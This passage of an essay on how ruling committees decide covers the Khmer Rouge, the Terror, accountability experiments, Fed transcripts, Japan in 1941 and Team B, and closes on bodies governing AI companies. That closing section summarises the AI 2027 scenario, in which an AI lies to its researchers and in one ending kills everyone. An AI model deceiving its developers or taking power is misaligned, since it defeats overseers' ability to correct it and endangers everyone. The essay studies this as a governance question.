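That comparison also suggests that Marxist ideology was not a sufficient cause, since both parties were Marxist-Leninist. The Khmer Rouge leaders had a more specific vision of a country of peasant workers without markets, religion or class differences, and the ECCC traced the main crimes to policies meant to achieve it. The link between ideology and the Terror in France is weaker. The historian François Furet thought the Terror was already implicit in revolutionary ideas about the people and their enemies. Tackett's evidence that the deputies changed between 1789 and 1793 makes Furet's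 explanation hard to accept unless it also includes the events that changed them.

Robespierre was not solely responsible for the Terror. He sponsored its worst law, but Billaud and Collot were at least as severe, and the killing continued while he stayed away from the committee.

Pol Pot is a stronger candidate. In its 2014 verdict, the ECCC found that he and Nuon Chea held ultimate decision-making power in the party, so the Standing Committee looks more like two rulers with powerful subordinates than seven equals. The Phnom Penh Post reported that Khieu Samphan told the court he "did not participate in decision-making processes". Pol Pot had died in 1998, so the defendants, like the survivors of the French committee, could safely blame a dead colleague. The judges found instead that the senior leaders had shared a common purpose.

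Historians disagree about how much control the top leaders had. Michael Vickery, in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984), stressed how much conditions varied between regions and thought that peasant anger pulled the leaders along. Ben Kiernan, in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), argued that Pol Pot's circle steadily imposed its will on the zones, partly by purging those who ran them. Steve Heder writes that the 1976 elections marked the consolidation of power by "Pol Pot and other top Communist Party leaders" over their former allies. Regional differences are easiest to find in the early years, and the purges fit Kiernan's account of growing central control. But Pol Pot needed three years to destroy his rivals in the zones, so he did not begin as an absolute ruler, and he had willing colleagues throughout.

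These two extreme cases show that joint authority does not by itself prevent atrocity, and that a committee can keep its collective form while its members live in fear of one another. Like Janis's fiascoes, they do not show how often this happens. They also cannot show a choice shift, because nobody recorded what each man would have done alone. Robespierre's reported outburst over Danton suggests that his colleagues may once have made him harsher, while Ieng Sary's warning suggests that Pol Pot once overrode a doubter.

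### A revolutionary leadership that moderated

China's leaders, by contrast, became more moderate after Mao Zedong died in 1976. In December 1978 the party's Central Committee praised Deng Xiaoping's work in 1975, before his second fall from power, and called for the whole party to focus on modernising the country, according to the communiqué reprinted in Beijing Review (2008). The Communist Party of China's *Resolution on CPC History* (1981) condemned the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade-long campaign against supposed enemies in the party and society, and held Mao chiefly responsible for it.

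This moderation had limits, since the party kept its monopoly on power and in February 1979 the same leadership invaded Vietnam, which had just overthrown the Khmer Rouge. The change also began with the death of a dominant leader, which lends some support to the view that one ruler can matter more than the committee around him.

Mao's death would have changed less if nobody had been left to reverse his policies. His purges killed some senior leaders and humiliated many more, but Deng and a number of other veterans survived and could return to office. They knew from experience what a purge could do to them. In Cambodia, most of the senior figures the party purged were dead within months.

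## What accountability does to group decisions

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's actions to an audience that can reward or punish. Accountability does not by itself restrain a ruling group. The Committee of Public Safety presided over mass killing even though it had to answer to the Convention every month, as did Cambodia's Standing Committee, which answered to nobody. The effect of accountability depends largely on who is in the audience and what the group thinks they want to hear.

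### When having to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes increases it. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed listeners whose views they don't know. It also helps if the listeners care more about how people reached a decision than about what they decided.

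Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Suppose a minister must present an invasion plan to a panel whose opinions she cannot guess. Her best preparation is to work out every objection it might raise. If she is presenting the plan to a prime minister who wants the invasion, she can simply agree with him. If she has already defended the plan in public, she will probably spend her time looking for reasons she was right.

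Professionals also adjust to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, while outcome accountability means being judged by its result. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, weighs the two for intelligence agencies. Outcome accountability can penalize analysts for sound forecasts that fail through bad luck, and analysts who fear this may stick to the consensus or cling to a forecast that is already failing. But under process accountability, people can learn to satisfy the procedure without thinking, as when a cabinet records that it considered alternatives after discussing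 them for two minutes.

Groups do better on hidden-profile tasks, where members must pool what each of them knows, when they have to justify how they reach their decision (process accountability). *Motivated information processing and group decision-making* (Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues, 2007) found that groups with this accountability chose the correct option more often because they handled the information more systematically. Groups whose members began with different preferences also decided better.

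### Accountable groups in a prison riot

*Managing Group Decision Making Processes* (Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld, 1991) tested whether accountability prevents groupthink. Working in groups, 140 Dutch social science students played the administrators of a prison during a riot and made three decisions in turn. Members of some groups expected to answer individually for the decisions, members of others expected to answer collectively, and the rest expected not to be questioned.

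Accountable groups found it harder to agree. Their members tried more often to influence the decision, had more equal influence over it, and took less risk. Individual accountability reduced the signs of groupthink more than collective accountability did. The researchers had predicted this because a member who answers only as part of a group can "hide in the crowd".

This experiment is good evidence that accountability makes groups more cautious, but weaker evidence that it improves their decisions. Esser reports that the accountable groups also made higher-quality decisions, but a single rater judged quality by comparing the decisions with two experts' answers. The experiment compared groups with other groups, so it does not show whether accountable groups were more cautious than their members would have been alone.

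A second experiment, reported in *Group Versus Individual Decision Making* (Kroon, van Kreveld and Rabbie, 1992), had groups rank six applicants for a business degree and only partly replicated the result. Accountability again reduced groupthink, but holding members individually accountable worked no better than holding the group collectively accountable. Accountability also had a stronger effect in groups of men than in groups of women.

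The first experiment created conditions for collective avoidance, 't Hart's term for shutting out the prospect of failure. Kroon and her colleagues did not expect accountability to help a group that is too optimistic. That seems right, because people who are sure they will succeed have no reason to dread explaining their decision afterwards. A government planning what it believes will be a short, popular war is in that position.

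### Answering to one's own side

The audience in the prison exercise had no stake in a fight, but the result is different when members answer to colleagues who are competing with another group. In a 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, 236 women at the University of Southampton each played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a single opponent, after the two had talked by video for a minute. Some played for themselves, and others belonged to groups of three that would share their winnings. Half the players expected to meet the two other people on their own side afterwards and discuss their choice, and half expected it to stay anonymous. The table shows how many chose to compete.

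| | Playing for oneself | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the choice with their own side | 14% | 50% |
| Expected to stay anonymous | 17% | 26% |

Groups usually compete more than individuals, but in this study the difference was statistically significant only among players who expected to answer to their own side. None of the players had to answer to the opponent.

The players' beliefs about their colleagues help explain this. About half of the group members thought their colleagues wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected to meet those colleagues. But this belief predicted their choices only if they expected a meeting. Accountability mainly gave them a reason to act on what they thought the group wanted. The evidence is not strong, because accountability's effect on the gap between groups and individuals was only marginally significant in an alternative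 analysis.

Wildschut and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. Group leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than leaders who did not, and accountable negotiators made fewer concessions. However, one bargaining study found that accountability made negotiators with a collectivist outlook more cooperative. Accountability seems to strengthen whatever behavior people believe their own side approves of.

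The same belief can distort discussion inside a group. Before three-person groups began their discussions, Morgan and Tindale asked each member what they wanted to do. When two of the three wanted to compete, the group competed 91% of the time. When two wanted to cooperate, the group cooperated only 48% of the time. If each member were equally likely to favour either choice, and unanimous groups did what their members wanted, majority voting would lead half of the groups to compete. At the rates Morgan and Tindale found, about 66% would. This sizeable choice shift towards conflict comes mostly from groups that competed even though two of their three members had wanted to cooperate.

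### Publishing the Federal Reserve's debates

An accident at the US Federal Reserve allowed economists to study accountability among people with real power. Staff had taped the meetings of its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Committee members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of every meeting had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones too, with a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

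Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), compared what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said in meetings between 1989 and 1997, before and after they knew that the public would read it. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with the interest rate Greenspan proposed, even after allowing for the state of the economy. Their formal votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change significantly. This fits the explanation that publicity made members less willing to disagree.

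The raw voting figures look different, with the share of votes against Greenspan's proposals falling from 8.9% before 1994 to 3.6% afterwards (Meade 2002, *Central Bank Decisions*). But that count covers a longer period and does not allow for economic conditions, and an earlier study found that dissent tends to decline the longer a chairman serves. The Fed also changed how it announced its decisions. Before 1994, it waited weeks after a meeting to issue a policy statement (Todd 2016, *A Corollary of Accountability*). A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 cannot separate these changes from the effect of the transcripts.

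Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still had reputations to make, so publication should have affected them more. The researchers used software to sort the words of each speech into topics, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members reported on the economy and Greenspan said little. He opened the second part by proposing a policy.

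In the first part, newcomers became better prepared after 1993. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed, their use of numbers rose by about half the earlier average, and they covered a wider range of topics. Economists call this the discipline effect. In the second part, they conformed. Relative to the same veterans, the number of questions they asked fell by about half the earlier average. They also covered fewer topics and used less of the language usually associated with dissent. When the researchers ran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences.

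The split within each meeting resembles the pattern in the laboratory experiments. Before anyone had said what the answer should be, members who expected scrutiny prepared carefully, but once the most powerful person in the room had announced his view, they deferred to it. If that also explains the split in the meetings, a chair could keep much of the benefit of publication by speaking last.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, because the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, talked about later. This shows that others were listening to the newcomers, but not that the committee chose better interest rates. The evidence of conformity is also limited, because the researchers found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken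 dissent.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of the advice, using records from 1970 to 2008. They agree that publication reduced dissent on average, but they estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, with better advice in recessions and worse advice in booms. The main reason was that members who usually leaned towards high or low rates suppressed that leaning to look competent and unbiased. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how members behave, because nobody can observe directly which policy was right.

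Publicity does not always produce agreement either. The Bank of England publishes its committee members' votes soon after each meeting, yet by Meade's count they voted against the proposed policy 16.6% of the time, about twice as often as members of the Fed's committee. The Bank holds each member individually accountable for the decision, and no member dominates the committee. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) attributes the Fed's united front to its committee's internal dynamics and the chair's unusual power. Having to answer to the public may lead members to speak up, but perhaps not if they also need the chair's goodwill.

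### Autocrats who answer to their colleagues

In a 2012 article and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks studied whether having colleagues who can remove them affects how often autocrats start conflicts. She classified autocracies by whether insiders could punish the leader and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers.

| | Civilian leadership | Military leadership |
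|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | Machine | Junta |
| Insiders cannot punish the leader | Boss | Strongman |

Using data mostly from the second half of the twentieth century, Weeks then estimated how often each type of regime started disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another. Machines started them about as rarely as democracies did. Juntas started them more often than machines, and bosses and strongmen started them most often. Leaders whom nobody could punish also tended to do worse in wars and to keep their jobs after losing.

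She argues that civilian insiders are wary of a leader who wants war because they could lose their comfortable positions in a defeat. Officers can also punish a leader, but their training makes them more inclined to see force as necessary and effective. Bosses and strongmen face no such check, and people who seize sole power may be unusually ambitious and violent to begin with.

The classification depends on judgments that are hard for outsiders to make, such as whether a leader personally controls the security forces. Cambodia's Standing Committee, for example, shared power more formally than in practice. Specialists may also be more likely to describe a leader as unchecked if they know that the country has attacked its neighbours.

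The causal claim is harder still to establish, because the events that shape a country's government can also cause disputes. A revolution can bring an ambitious leader to power and start quarrels with the neighbours at the same time, and a foreign threat can give a leader an excuse to sideline his colleagues. Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Most of the disputes also stopped well short of war. Still, the ranking, in which committees of civilians come out best, is the best available evidence on how sole rulers compare with ruling committees in foreign policy.

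### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan in 1941, which Weeks treats as a junta, shows how collective rule can fail. It had no dictator, and its leaders made policy at liaison conferences, where the prime minister, the foreign minister and a few other ministers met the heads of the army and navy. They decided by unanimous agreement, without voting, and Emperor Hirohito customarily approved the result. Much of what historians know about these meetings comes from notes kept by the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, which Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

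In July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States responded by cutting off most of Japan's oil. The navy had enough oil for perhaps two years. Its chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that he was not sure Japan could win a war. Even so, on 6 September the leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy had not succeeded by early October.

When the deadline came, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe wanted to keep negotiating, which would have required concessions over China. Army Minister Hideki Tojo refused to withdraw the troops there. The navy minister privately hoped to avoid war but would not say openly that the navy could not fight one, and he left the decision to Konoe. For years the navy had justified its budget by preparing to fight the United States. Konoe resigned and Tojo replaced him. The palace instructed Tojo to reconsider the question from the beginning.

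On 1 November the conference debated for about 17 hours. The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan did nothing, and Nagano said he did not know. Nagano would answer for the first two years of a war but not for what came later. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, also argued against fighting. The conference agreed to continue negotiating until the end of the month and to go to war if the talks failed. Togo thought of resigning, but a former prime minister persuaded him that whoever replaced him would be keener on war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

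Groupthink explains little of Japan's decision for war in 1941, because members raised the crucial doubts and nobody answered them. Decisions had to be unanimous, but this did not help the doubters, because the September agreement had made war the default and any minister could block a retreat from it. Each man answered mainly to his own organisation, and nobody had to answer for the war as a whole. An army minister who gave up China would have enraged his officers, and officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and several senior statesmen in 1936.

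A dictator might have chosen no better than Japan's leaders did. Adolf Hitler declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, with little consultation. The loss of oil would have pushed any Japanese ruler who refused to leave China towards a gamble. But Konoe wanted to keep talking, and with sole authority in October he would probably have at least delayed the war.

### What the audience punishes

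To compare these audiences, Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts judging which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Suppose the evidence follows bell curves, and an analyst catches 84% of the countries with such programmes while wrongly accusing 16% of the rest. If her superiors punish her only for missing programmes, she can lower her standard of proof and catch 98%, but she will then wrongly accuse half of the innocent countries, because she is no better at telling the two groups apart.

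Ruling groups face the same kind of pressure. Japanese officers were ready to punish a leader for backing down, so leaders risked war instead. Colleagues in a civilian machine are more willing to punish a leader for losing a war, which makes attacking less attractive but could also make a government too slow to resist a real threat. An audience from the group's own side is likely to inflame a dispute if it admires toughness and expects others to suffer the consequences. The most reliable restraint probably comes from people who would also suffer if the plan failed, can remove the leader without risking their lives, and question the plan before anyone has committed to it.

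## Devil's advocates, multiple advocacy and rival teams

A leader who wants people to question a plan early can assign someone to attack it, listen to supporters of rival plans argue, ask for written opinions before anyone talks, or have a second team check the first. Experimenters have tested devil's advocates and early disagreement on students and managers. The evidence on rival advocates and rival teams comes mostly from the American government.

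### Devil's advocates

The Catholic Church gave the title of devil's advocate to the official who argued against making someone a saint. In an organisation, one member or a small team usually criticises a plan and its assumptions without having to offer an alternative, and the planners then answer the criticisms or revise the plan. In a related procedure, dialectical inquiry, a second team designs a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two teams debate. For example, if a general's plan assumes that civilians will welcome the invaders, a devil's advocate gives reasons to doubt this, while the second team in a dialectical inquiry assumes that civilians will resist and plans for that.

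Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory research found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both procedures had improved groups' performance compared with relying on experts without organised conflict. In an experiment that David Schweiger and two colleagues published in 1986, groups using either procedure made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and accepted the decisions less readily. A prime minister who has to hold a cabinet together might therefore drop the procedure even if it improves decisions.

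The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that feigned disagreement works as well as sincere disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues tested this. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed. A third person, B, argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that B meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted all the arguments, so B's were the same in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with further support for their original view.

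In that experiment, nobody knew what the devil's advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added one version in which people knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position and another in which they knew that the advocate disagreed. They also counted and rated the solutions that people produced. A sincere dissenter helped more than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed the assigned position. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

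Sincere disagreement also changes what information a group seeks. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. When the groups then looked for further information, those with a real minority were less inclined to seek information that supported their preferred option, and a minority corrected this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising several such experiments, report that a devil's advocate reduces the bias, but less than real disagreement does, and that the bias is stronger in groups with a directive leader.

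A leader should therefore look first for someone who actually opposes the plan, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody does. These experiments measured thoughts, solutions and reading choices in short sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether a minister would keep listening to the same critic for a year.

### Multiple advocacy

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system in which officials who already favour different policies argue before the president, who makes the final decision. George thought this needed three conditions. The advocates should have comparable influence, expertise, information, staff and skill in debate. The president or a senior assistant has to supervise the process and correct any imbalance. The participants also need enough time for a real exchange of arguments.

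George called the supervising assistant a custodian. If nobody powerful supports an option, the custodian finds someone to argue for it and gives them staff. If the president depends on one agency for information, the custodian opens another channel. George thought that an assistant who also advised on policy, spoke for the administration in public or ran operations would find it hard to do this fairly. He wanted to prevent failures such as letting only a plan's supporters check its key assumptions, as happened when the CIA assessed its own chances at the Bay of Pigs.

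I. M. Destler replied to George in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. He doubted that presidents would accept multiple advocacy or give it the time it needs, and that an assistant working so closely with a president could stay neutral. He also argued that competition among officials could make it harder for a president to control policy and get it carried out. George conceded that the system had drawbacks and would not suit every decision, but defended it as a way to improve the options that reach a president.

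Destler's point about neutrality is strong, because a president wants the opinion of the assistant he sees every day. But the system can work for a time. Roger Porter, who helped to run President Ford's Economic Policy Board, later described the board as an example of multiple advocacy. His account is useful but comes from an insider, and nobody has tested George's system by giving some governments a custodian and others none. George's first condition at least explains why letting one dissenter speak achieves so little. When George Ball argued against the Vietnam War in 1965, for example, he had far less staff support than the Defense Department.

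### Written judgments before discussion

An easier remedy is to have each member write down a recommendation, an estimate of the plan's chance of working, and their reasons before hearing anyone else's. This preserves differences of opinion that discussion would otherwise remove before the group could learn from them.

Suppose five ministers privately put an invasion's chance of success at 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and speak in that order. The first says 70%, and each of the others gives a figure halfway between their own view and the average of the figures they have heard. The stated figures are then about 70%, 65%, 54%, 46% and 39%, so three of the five ministers say the invasion will probably succeed. Sealed written estimates would have shown that three of the five privately thought it would probably fail.

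Jan Lorenz and three colleagues measured this loss of variety in an experiment published in 2011. They asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions several times. When students could see one another's estimates, their answers converged and they grew more confident, but their average answer did not become reliably more accurate.

Differences of opinion help most when each member holds different facts. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task with four job candidates. Groups whose members had all privately preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand did better, even when every member had preferred a wrong candidate, partly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

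In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. A chair should therefore collect written judgments first, then have members share the facts they have, and only then reveal who prefers what.

### Why the CIA let in a rival team

The best-documented rival team in government is Team B. In 1976 it checked the National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which the CIA and other American intelligence agencies produced every year. The president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought the estimate too optimistic. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had accused the agencies of persistently underestimating Soviet missile deployments. The CIA then raised its figure for Soviet military spending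 from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The change meant that Soviet industry was less efficient than analysts had thought, not that it was making more weapons, but it also made people doubt the agency's other figures.

The board proposed a competing analysis in August 1975. The director of central intelligence, William Colby, resisted it, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. By then President Ford was struggling to hold off Ronald Reagan in the Republican primaries, where Reagan was attacking Ford's policy of détente with Moscow.

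Three separate B teams examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found the two technical teams, on missiles and air defences, the most useful because they and the official analysts had learned from each other. But the technical teams were not necessarily right. In September 1976 one of their members suggested that Soviet air defences might let through only 10–15% of attacking bombers, according to CIA minutes. The United States overestimated those defences for years, and in the mid-1980s its intelligence agencies also sharply lowered their estimate of the accuracy of the most threatening Soviet missiles.

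The panel on objectives became famous, and "Team B" usually refers to it. Its chairman, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, gives his account in *Team B* (1986). The CIA had first approached two other people to chair it, but neither took the job. Pipes picked two members from a list the CIA supplied and recommended nine more people, two of whom the CIA rejected. The final ten included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. In their report, the CIA's declassified *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat".

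The panel also had a one-sided task, which was to find out whether the evidence could support a more threatening view of Soviet aims. Pipes had asked whether he should act as a judge or an advocate, and officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), members agreed at that meeting to write a "lawyer's brief" and agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including the belief that Soviet military policy was basically defensive. Staff ordered the panel's library of documents after the meeting.

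### Arguing from Soviet intentions

Pipes and his colleagues thought that official analysts relied too much on satellite photographs and other "hard" data, and too little on what Soviet leaders and generals wrote. They argued that, without evidence about motives, analysts had fallen into "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts supposed that Moscow wanted nuclear weapons only to deter an attack. Pipes's panel concluded from Soviet doctrine and behaviour that Moscow wanted global dominance and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

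The panel then used this conclusion to interpret weapons whose purpose was unclear. The Backfire was a new bomber that could easily reach Western Europe or China. The panel conceded that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft to refuel it and had not based it where it could readily attack the United States. But every Backfire the Americans had seen could refuel in the air, and the panel thought the Soviets might be building too many for regional use alone. It therefore thought it reasonable to believe that they had also designed the plane for intercontinental missions.

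The panel made a worse mistake about submarines. It knew that the Soviets had spent heavily on detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet nobody had seen a working system. The panel found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Suppose there was a 50% chance that such a system existed, and that American intelligence would have spotted a real one half the time. Seeing nothing should then have lowered the chance that it existed to 33%.

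The table compares some of the panel's judgments with later events.

| What the panel wrote in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| There might be 500 Backfires by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 in 1984 |
| The Soviets might have deployed a new way to detect submarines | No such system appeared, and American missile submarines remained almost undetectable |
| Mobile equipment and anti-aircraft missiles could together provide a significant defence against nuclear missiles | The Soviets never built such a defence |
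| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to limit Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Purchases of military hardware hardly grew between 1976 and 1981, and economic strain later helped to destroy the Soviet state |

The Soviet Union built almost 500 Backfires in total, according to The Space Review, and divided them between medium-range bombing and attacks on ships. The panel had hedged most of these judgments with words such as "perhaps" and "could". But nearly all its errors overstated Soviet strength, and bad luck would have produced errors in both directions.

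### What the defenders say it corrected

The official estimates had faults. In the 1960s, analysts had predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. Senator Malcolm Wallop recalled in the Senate committee's report that when the Soviet Union came close to the American number, analysts thought it unlikely to go much further, but it did. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal draft review by the intelligence agencies' own staff, upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Analysts had expected Moscow to be content with rough equality, although Soviet military writings available at the time pointed to a desire for superiority.

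The same reviewers wrote that Team B had "asserted, not documented" its alternative. They also rejected its suggestion that analysts had played down the threat to suit policymakers, and found that the estimates had changed slowly as the evidence changed. So Team B was right about a fault in the analysts' reasoning but did not establish its own conclusions. Generals who write about winning a nuclear war may be describing their job, and their writings do not show that their political leaders expected to survive one.

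The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. The agency sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalled that one question left the analysts' spokesman silent, with his mouth open. He wrote that by December the official team was presenting an estimate that agreed with his panel on all essential points. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence denied that the challenge had completely reversed the estimate. But the final text said that the Soviets were seeking the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war, and the State Department's intelligence chief added a note saying that the estimate exaggerated the threat.

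Pipes thought that later estimates were much better, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and thought it had intimidated people with more balanced views. The uneven meeting in November supports his claim about intimidation, whatever the organisers intended.

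### Dissenters who agree with each other

Pipes's panel was an excellent source of dissent by Nemeth's standard, because its members meant what they said. But they all leaned the same way, like the groups in the experiments on group polarization, and none of them had the job of arguing that the official estimate might already be too alarming. Pipes did remember heated exchanges, and for a while he expected separate majority and minority reports. Nobody recorded what each member thought beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether discussion made them more extreme.

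One-sided review can distort estimates even if every criticism is correct. Suppose an agency underestimates the number of an enemy's bombers by 100 in half its reports and overestimates it by 100 in the other half, so that its average error is zero. If a review team corrects only the underestimates, half the reports become accurate, the other half are still 100 too high, and the agency now overestimates by 50 on average.

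The Senate committee recommended that outside reviewers represent a broad range of opinion. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan objected that the review was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been too low, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He compared it to choosing sceptics in 1962 to review the mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. Both arguments have merit, though a panel that includes everyone may produce another compromise. Wallop's preference for several competing teams suggests a way to address both concerns. One team could argue that the threat is greater than estimated and another that it is smaller, with equally senior people on each side and a manager who favours neither.

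### Leaders who want to hear dissent

Kennedy came close to this arrangement in the Cuban missile crisis, when his advisers split into teams with rival plans. He had not yet announced a decision, and he was willing to change his mind. Neither George's custodian nor a devil's advocate can make a leader willing to do that. A leader who has already decided can let the critic speak and then carry on, as Johnson seems to have done with Ball. If the leader also punishes critics, the next person to play the role will raise harmless objections.

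A permanent office for dissent has the same weakness. Israel's military intelligence set one up after the surprise attack of 1973 and still had one when Hamas attacked in October 2023. Such an office can write a good warning, but someone with authority has to take it seriously enough to move troops.

Rules can help a little when a leader is reluctant to invite dissent. A ruling committee can require sealed written judgments before every major vote, give opponents of a plan their own staff and access to the same intelligence, and make the plan's supporters answer objections in writing. An advisory group cannot impose such rules on a ruler who can dismiss it. A ruling committee would do best to adopt them in a quiet period, before there is bad news that its members would prefer not to hear, as in Bénabou's model.

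## Committees that direct powerful AI

A few small groups already oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some writers expect a single committee to end up with more power than any cabinet has ever had. Nobody has studied a group that directs an AI system more capable than its members. Findings about cabinets, students and central bankers therefore apply to such a group only by inference, and some of these inferences are stronger than others.

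### Existing and proposed bodies

In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the fictional American company OpenBrain finds that its AI has been lying to its researchers. Company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to carry on or return to a less capable model. China is only months behind, and the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down. In one ending they carry on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down, and an oversight committee of company leaders and officials gains control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The committee uses it mostly for the world's good, but this depends on the members' goodwill, because by then the AI has given them power over everyone else.

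Others have proposed putting several governments in charge. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964. The United States held most of the votes at first, but needed other members' support for important decisions. But a joint project would also remove the rivals who might restrain whoever ran it.

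A board's legal powers can far exceed its real ones, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board couldn't run the company without them. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

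OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee the following year, with Altman as a member until September 2024. Up to then the committee could only make recommendations, but Fortune (2024) reported that it would now supervise safety evaluations and could delay the launch of a model. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI promised in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board.

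In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, to its board and its safety committee. He too will observe the company's board without a vote. The committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, so it can delay a launch, but it does not run the company. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, so the supervisors are less separate from the people they supervise.

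Anthropic divides authority differently, between a trust and its founders. It designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the company's new structure before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under this structure, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

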